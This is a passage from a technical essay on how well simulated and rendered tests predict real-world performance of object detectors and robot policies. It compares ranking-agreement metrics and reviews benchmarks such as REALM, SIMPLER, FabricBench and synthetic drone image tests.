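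| Distance to the other car | Trained and tested in simulation (%) | Trained and tested on real data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 33 m | 99.9 | 90.4 |
| 67 to 100 m | 89.5 | 16.3 |
| Drop (points) | 10.4 | 74.1 |

The simulation correctly showed that distance hurts detection, but the drop was only a seventh as large as in reality. Someone who saw only the 89.5% figure might have concluded that the detector works well at long range.

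In log-odds, the drop is larger in simulation (4.6 against 3.9), mostly because 99.9% is so close to 100%. This conversion is rough, since average precision isn't a simple share of correct answers, but the result is another reason to trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

Labelling errors may explain part of the real drop. Huch and colleagues labelled the cars' positions using GPS recordings that weren't synchronised with the LiDAR, and in one frame the label was about 0.8 metres too far back. The cars are 4.88 metres long, so a perfectly placed box would overlap such a label by only 72%, barely enough to count as correct. These errors were more common at long range.

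The table doesn't show how a single trained model would react to simulated input, because each detector was trained on its own kind of data. Huch and colleagues also tested the detector trained on real data on the simulated point clouds, which is closer to a stress test. That detector again did worse at greater distances. Over all distances, it scored 62.5% on the simulated data and 52.0% on the real data.

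When the researchers added random errors of about 2 centimetres to the simulated measurements, the detector's score fell to 52.3%, almost the same as on real data. The simulated data still differed from the real data at long range, where combining many scans produced a recognisable car only in the simulation. The correction also may not suit other detectors. PointPillars, which was also trained on real data, scored 20.7% on the original simulated data and 41.1% on the real data, whereas the first detector had scored higher on the simulated data.

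A second comparison comes from tests that change the camera position. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *G³VLA*, gave robot policies precise information about where their cameras were. They tested these policies and the ordinary versions in simulation and on a real robot, using camera positions left out of training. The table shows the results for π0, one of the ordinary policies, averaged over the saved checkpoints they tested.

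| Test of π0 | Familiar views (%) | New views (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tabletop tasks | 86.1 | 80.6 | 5.5 |
| Moving a real test tube | 68.8 | 50.0 | 18.8 |
| Pouring real nuts | 100 | 72.9 | 27.1 |

The real-robot tests covered four policies on two tasks at two stages of training, for a total of 16 comparisons. The new views lowered the score in 14 comparisons, made no difference in one and raised it in one. Each score comes from only 8 trials with familiar views or 12 with new ones, so a single comparison is weak evidence, but the overall direction is clear.

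We can't conclude from the larger drops in the real tests that rendering changed the size of the drop, because the real tasks were different and the policies had learned from fewer demonstrations and camera positions. The researchers also trained separate policies for simulation and reality, as with the LiDAR detectors.

Peng, Wang and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison. They moved objects or changed their appearance in roughly matched real and simulated scenes, and tested three policies in both. Safe success changed in the same direction in simulation and reality in every case but one, where the real score was already as low as it could go. However, they had fine-tuned the policies on simulated demonstrations, so the simulated test scenes looked similar to images in the training data.

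### One factor hurts more than another

A tester with limited time may want to know whether to fix a model's problems with lighting or with object position first. Rendered tests can help with this choice only if the relative sizes of the two effects are correct, as well as their directions.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares factors in three simulators and on a real robot arm. The researchers tested five policies on up to nine tabletop tasks. They changed the picture (blur, contrast and light), the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction, or the object the robot had to handle. For each policy, they calculated

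sensitivity = (best score − score under this change) / (best score − worst score)

The best and worst scores are the policy's highest and lowest across the kinds of change, so a sensitivity of 0 marks the least harmful change and 1 the most harmful. The table gives the averages over the five policies.

| Test | Picture | Layout | Wording | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
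| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | Not tested |

REALM ranked all four factors by harm in the same order as tests on the real robot. VLA-Arena ranked layout as the most harmful, but new objects did more harm on the real robot. In SIMPLER, changes to the picture did much more relative harm than in reality, so a developer who relied on it might have worked on lighting and blur when the policies needed improvement with new objects.

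These figures don't show how large the differences are, because a policy whose scores range from 50% to 52% gets the same 0 and 1 as one whose scores range from 10% to 90%. The order also depends on how strongly the tester varies each factor, as it did in Galella and colleagues' test of camera distance. If the simulated lamp dims by 90% and the real one by 20%, lighting will look more important in simulation even if the renderer is perfect. A tester should therefore match the simulated and real ranges before comparing the orders.

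### How to measure agreement between rankings

Rendered tests can show which of two models is better even when the scores themselves are wrong. If both models score 20 points too low on renders, the better one still scores higher. Researchers therefore test several models both in simulation and in reality, and measure how well the two sets of scores agree.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. With x for a model's simulated score, y for its real score, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages, it is

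r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Spearman correlation uses only the order. If there are no ties, D is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, it is

ρ = 1 − 6ΣD² / (n(n² − 1))

Both measures equal 1 for perfect agreement and are near 0 when there is no relationship. But Spearman correlation counts a mix-up between two nearly equal models the same as one between a good model and a bad one. *SimFoundry* (2026), a paper on building simulated scenes, therefore adds the mean maximum rank violation. For each model, the tester finds every other model that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest difference in real scores among those pairs. A model with no such pairs gets 0. The measure is the average of these values over all models, so lower is better.

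The invented scores below show the difference.

| Model | Real score (%) | Simulator A (%) | Simulator B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| 3 | 58 | 45 | 40 |
| 4 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Pearson correlation | – | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Spearman correlation | – | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | – | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Each simulator swaps two models that are next to each other in the real ranking, so their Spearman correlations are equal. But the models simulator A swaps are only 2 points apart on real images, while simulator B would lead a developer to choose a model 20 points worse than the best one. Simulator A is therefore more useful, even though its scores are 13 to 20 points too low.

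A high correlation can also be misleading when it combines several tasks. Suppose two models score 90% and 80% on an easy real task, and 20% and 10% on a hard one. In simulation, they score 80% and 90% on the easy task, and 10% and 20% on the hard one. The simulator ranks the two models in the wrong order on both tasks, yet the correlation over all four pairs of scores is 0.96 because both models still score much higher on the easy task. *H2RBench* (2026), a test of how well robots learn from human demonstrations, calculates its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task but measures rank violations within each task.

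### Does the better model in simulation win in reality?

Simulated rankings can be almost useless for predicting real ones. An early study, *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian et al., 2020), tested nine navigation models on a real robot and in a virtual copy of the same laboratory. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. Some models had learned to slide along walls after hitting them, which the simulator allowed but a real robot couldn't do. After the researchers changed the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. A simulator fault distorts rankings most when some models benefit from it more than others.

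SIMPLER, introduced in 2024 for robots that handle objects, did better. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, its results had a correlation of 0.924 with real ones for six saved versions of policies on three kinds of task. Its mean maximum rank violation was 0.056, so each policy's worst misordering involved a real difference of 5.6 points on average.

Several newer studies also report close agreement. *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated runs across three policies, seven tasks and five kinds of change. Real and simulated scores were strongly correlated, both overall and under each kind of change. π0's attention maps also covered similar parts of the real and simulated pictures, with a cosine similarity of 0.85. This is some evidence that π0 uses the same mechanism on both, though most of the overlap between the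 maps may have little to do with the policy's decisions.

*MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares simulated scores for picking up objects with results from 752 real trials and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98. Its correlations for opening and closing are also positive but less certain, because they are based on fewer real trials. Peng, Wang and colleagues found the same ranking of three policies in all four of their matched settings.

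*A Practical Recipe* compares three simulators, with less encouraging results. Their average Spearman correlations with the real robot were 0.70 for REALM, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER. The comparison covers only five policies, so a random order has about a 12% chance of reaching 0.70 on any one kind of change. VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real robot when the instructions changed, but its correlation was zero when the picture changed.

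The real ranking is uncertain too. The researchers ran each policy only five times per task for each kind of change, or about 45 times per kind of change over nine tasks. If two policies each succeed about half the time, the 95% interval for the difference in their success rates would be roughly plus or minus 21 points, even if all the runs were independent. Some of the apparent mistakes may therefore reflect chance differences between policies that perform about equally well.

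The three simulators were more alike in identifying the best policy than their correlations suggest. REALM and VLA-Arena each identified the policy that performed best in real tests for three of the four kinds of change, and SIMPLER did so for two of three. In a separate experiment in REALM, the researchers replaced a banana with five other objects, such as a carrot and a cucumber. The policies' scores changed but their order didn't, which suggests that a ranking may stay the same despite small differences in content, at least on one task.

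Briefly fine-tuning the policies on simulated demonstrations also improved the rankings, raising the average Spearman correlation in REALM from 0.70 to 0.88. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator was less accurate about which changes hurt performance most than it had been without any fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the policies had become too specialised in the simulated tasks, which is one risk of adapting a model in order to diagnose it.

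Simulators can also help developers choose between versions of one model. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), a policy for packing a soft toy did best after 5,000 training steps and much worse after 7,000, both in simulation and in reality, so a developer could have used the simulated score alone to stop training at about the right time.

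### Two tests with synthetic drone pictures

The drone study *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) is closer to image classification, because the models only had to find objects in pictures. Its synthetic pictures came from image generators, so it doesn't directly test rendering.

In one test, four systems looked for debris on roads in 76 real drone pictures and 200 synthetic ones. The score was F1, which combines correct detections (TP), false alarms (FP) and missed objects (FN):

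F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The other test measured the average precision of four detectors on eight kinds of object, such as cars and pedestrians. The table shows both scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | Model | Real | Synthetic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road debris | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74.2 | 66.7 | −7.5 |
| Road debris | Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2 | 44.3 | −9.9 |
| Road debris | LocateAnything-3B | 51.8 | 39.5 | −12.3 |
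| Road debris | Rex-Omni | 46.7 | 26.2 | −20.5 |
| Eight kinds of object | Faster R-CNN | 20.5 | 26.4 | +5.9 |
| Eight kinds of object | RF-DETR | 19.1 | 39.1 | +20.0 |
| Eight kinds of object | YOLO11m | 19.0 | 31.4 | +12.4 |
| Eight kinds of object | YOLOv8m | 18.3 | 31.2 | +13.0 |

For road debris, all four systems scored lower on synthetic pictures than on real ones, but their order stayed the same. Zhi and colleagues resampled the pictures 10,000 times, and Gemini came first every time on both sets. They could confirm only Gemini's lead over each of the other three systems, whose scores were too close together to confirm their order.

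In the test with eight kinds of object, Faster R-CNN ranked first on the real pictures and last on the synthetic ones, which reversed the order of three of the six pairs of detectors.

The size of the lead on real pictures explains much of the difference. Gemini led Qwen by 20 points on the real pictures, and their synthetic gaps differed by only 2.4 points, far too little to reverse the order. Faster R-CNN led RF-DETR by only 1.3 points, while their gaps differed by 14.1. The same reasoning applies to leads on renders. If models' gaps typically differ by up to 10 points, a model that leads by 30 points on renders is probably also better on photographs, but a 5-point lead is very weak evidence of this.

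Differences in content may also explain the reversal. The real pictures in that test came from VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs, while the synthetic ones showed scenes such as fires, illegal fishing and street vending. In a separate comparison, Zhi and colleagues found that the synthetic pictures contained too few very small objects. They didn't calculate uncertainty for the test that showed the reversal, and only 2.2 points separated the four detectors on the real pictures, so even the ranking on real pictures may be partly luck.

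### A more robust model

Saying that one model is more robust than another is a stronger claim than saying it scores higher. A generally capable model tends to do better on both renders and photographs, and this alone can make the two rankings agree. To compare robustness, the tester has to check whether one model's accuracy drops less than its ordinary accuracy would predict.

Taori and colleagues (2020) did this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, with 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. They defined

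effective robustness = accuracy on the new pictures − accuracy expected from the ordinary score

Suppose models that score 75% on ImageNet usually score 63% on a newer set of photographs. A model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 66% on the newer set then has an effective robustness of 3 points.

Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise or simulated fog, often gave little or no robustness to natural differences between sets of photographs. Training on larger and more varied collections helped most. Consistent with these findings, updating normalization statistics did not help much on ObjectNet.

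Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) disputed the general claim in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They found that training on artificially altered pictures can improve performance on some real changes, particularly in texture and fine detail, but not on others, such as differences between countries. Whether results carry over to real images therefore seems to depend on how closely the artificial change resembles the real one. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, and most of their artificial changes were edits to photographs, not new 3D renders. Rendering an object from a new angle is much closer to what a real camera does than adding noise is, so rendered and real results may still match better for viewpoint.

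In the robot study by Peng, Wang and colleagues, simulation also predicted general ability better than a more specific weakness. Simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.91 for completing the task and 0.88 for completing it safely, but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. When one policy had a lower violation rate than another in simulation, it also had a lower rate on the real robot in only two of six cases.

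Part of this disagreement may come from the scoring, because software detected violations in simulation while a person judged them on the real robot. With 30 runs per setting, chance also matters. But the simulator's correct ranking of the policies by success was not a good reason to trust its ranking of them by violations.

### The size of the drop

Simulated tests can rank tasks or models well but still give scores that are far too high or too low. *FabricBench* (2026) tests one policy, π0.5, on six tasks with cloth and bags.

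| Task | Simulated success (%) | Real success (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift silk | 98 | 70 | +28 |
| Pack a snack | 92 | 85 | +7 |
| Flatten silk | 86 | 65 | +21 |
| Flatten a T-shirt | 82 | 55 | +27 |
| Carry a bag | 66 | 50 | +16 |
| Fold a T-shirt | 36 | 35 | +1 |

The tasks rank in nearly the same order by simulated success as by real success, with only the top two swapped, so the Spearman correlation is 0.94. Its 95% interval is wide, from 0.26 to 0.99, because the researchers ran each real task only 20 times. Success was higher in simulation for every task, by 1 to 28 points.

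A tester can't correct for this by subtracting the average difference of about 17 points, because that would turn the accurate 36% for folding a T-shirt into 19%. A correction from one simulator may also have the wrong sign for another. In *DREAM* (2026), which rebuilds real scenes in simulation, simulated success was usually 7 to 14 points lower than real success, although the comparison between policies remained valid.

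Simulated and real scores can agree much more closely. In *Genie Sim Benchmark*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two for 22 combinations of robot and task. They matched the layouts one by one and used policies that they or earlier researchers had run on both real and simulated robots. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated scores differed from the real ones by 0.04 on average, with individual differences from −0.11 to +0.08. The correlation was 0.97, but it mainly reflects how difficult each task was rather than which model was better.

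Some of this accuracy comes from calibrating the simulator to the physical behaviour of the robots and objects. Yang and colleagues compared scores before and after calibration for 14 of the combinations. The average error fell from 0.055 to 0.044. The error shrank for eight combinations, stayed the same for five and grew for one. The scores give credit for partly completed tasks, so they aren't success rates.

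Small errors in two scores can add up to a large error in the drop between them. If a simulator's score is 0.08 too high for an ordinary scene and 0.11 too low for a changed scene, the simulator overstates the drop by 0.19.

### This exact scene fails

Leclerc and colleagues found 85% agreement between renders and photographs. This is among the best evidence that individual failures can recur on real images, but they tested one old classifier on eight objects in one room. Most of the robot studies report averages over many runs, which can match even when the individual failures differ.

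The road-debris test suggests how this can happen. Rex-Omni found about as many true pieces of debris per picture in the synthetic set as in the real one, but its false alarms rose from 1.9 per real picture to 10.2 per synthetic picture. Someone collecting its mistakes from the synthetic pictures would mostly have found false alarms, although on the real pictures it missed more debris than it falsely reported. The synthetic pictures weren't matched to the real ones, so the test can't show whether any particular mistake would recur on a real picture.

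Researchers who test self-driving software face the same problem. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco et al., 2021) compares a small physical car with its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its surroundings. Some test results carried over from the twin to the physical car, but important differences remained even though the copy was faithful. The paper also cites earlier work by Borg and colleagues, who found low agreement between two simulators. If a failure appears in only one of two simulators, at least one of them must misrepresent how the real car would behave.

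One response is to combine simulators. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) tested lane-keeping software in several general-purpose simulators and combined the results. The combined failure rate closely followed the rate in a digital twin of a small physical car, and the paper suggests that this method could predict real failures more reliably than a single simulator. But the method predicted the digital twin's failures, and the twin is itself a simulation. If all the simulators overestimate tyre grip, their results can match and still miss a bend where the physical car would leave the road.

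Tests of a moving car or robot also need repeated runs, because small differences at the start can grow as it moves. A single rendered run and a single real run can agree or disagree by luck, so the tester should run the same scene many times in each setting and compare how often the car or robot fails. Even if the failure rates match, the causes may differ.
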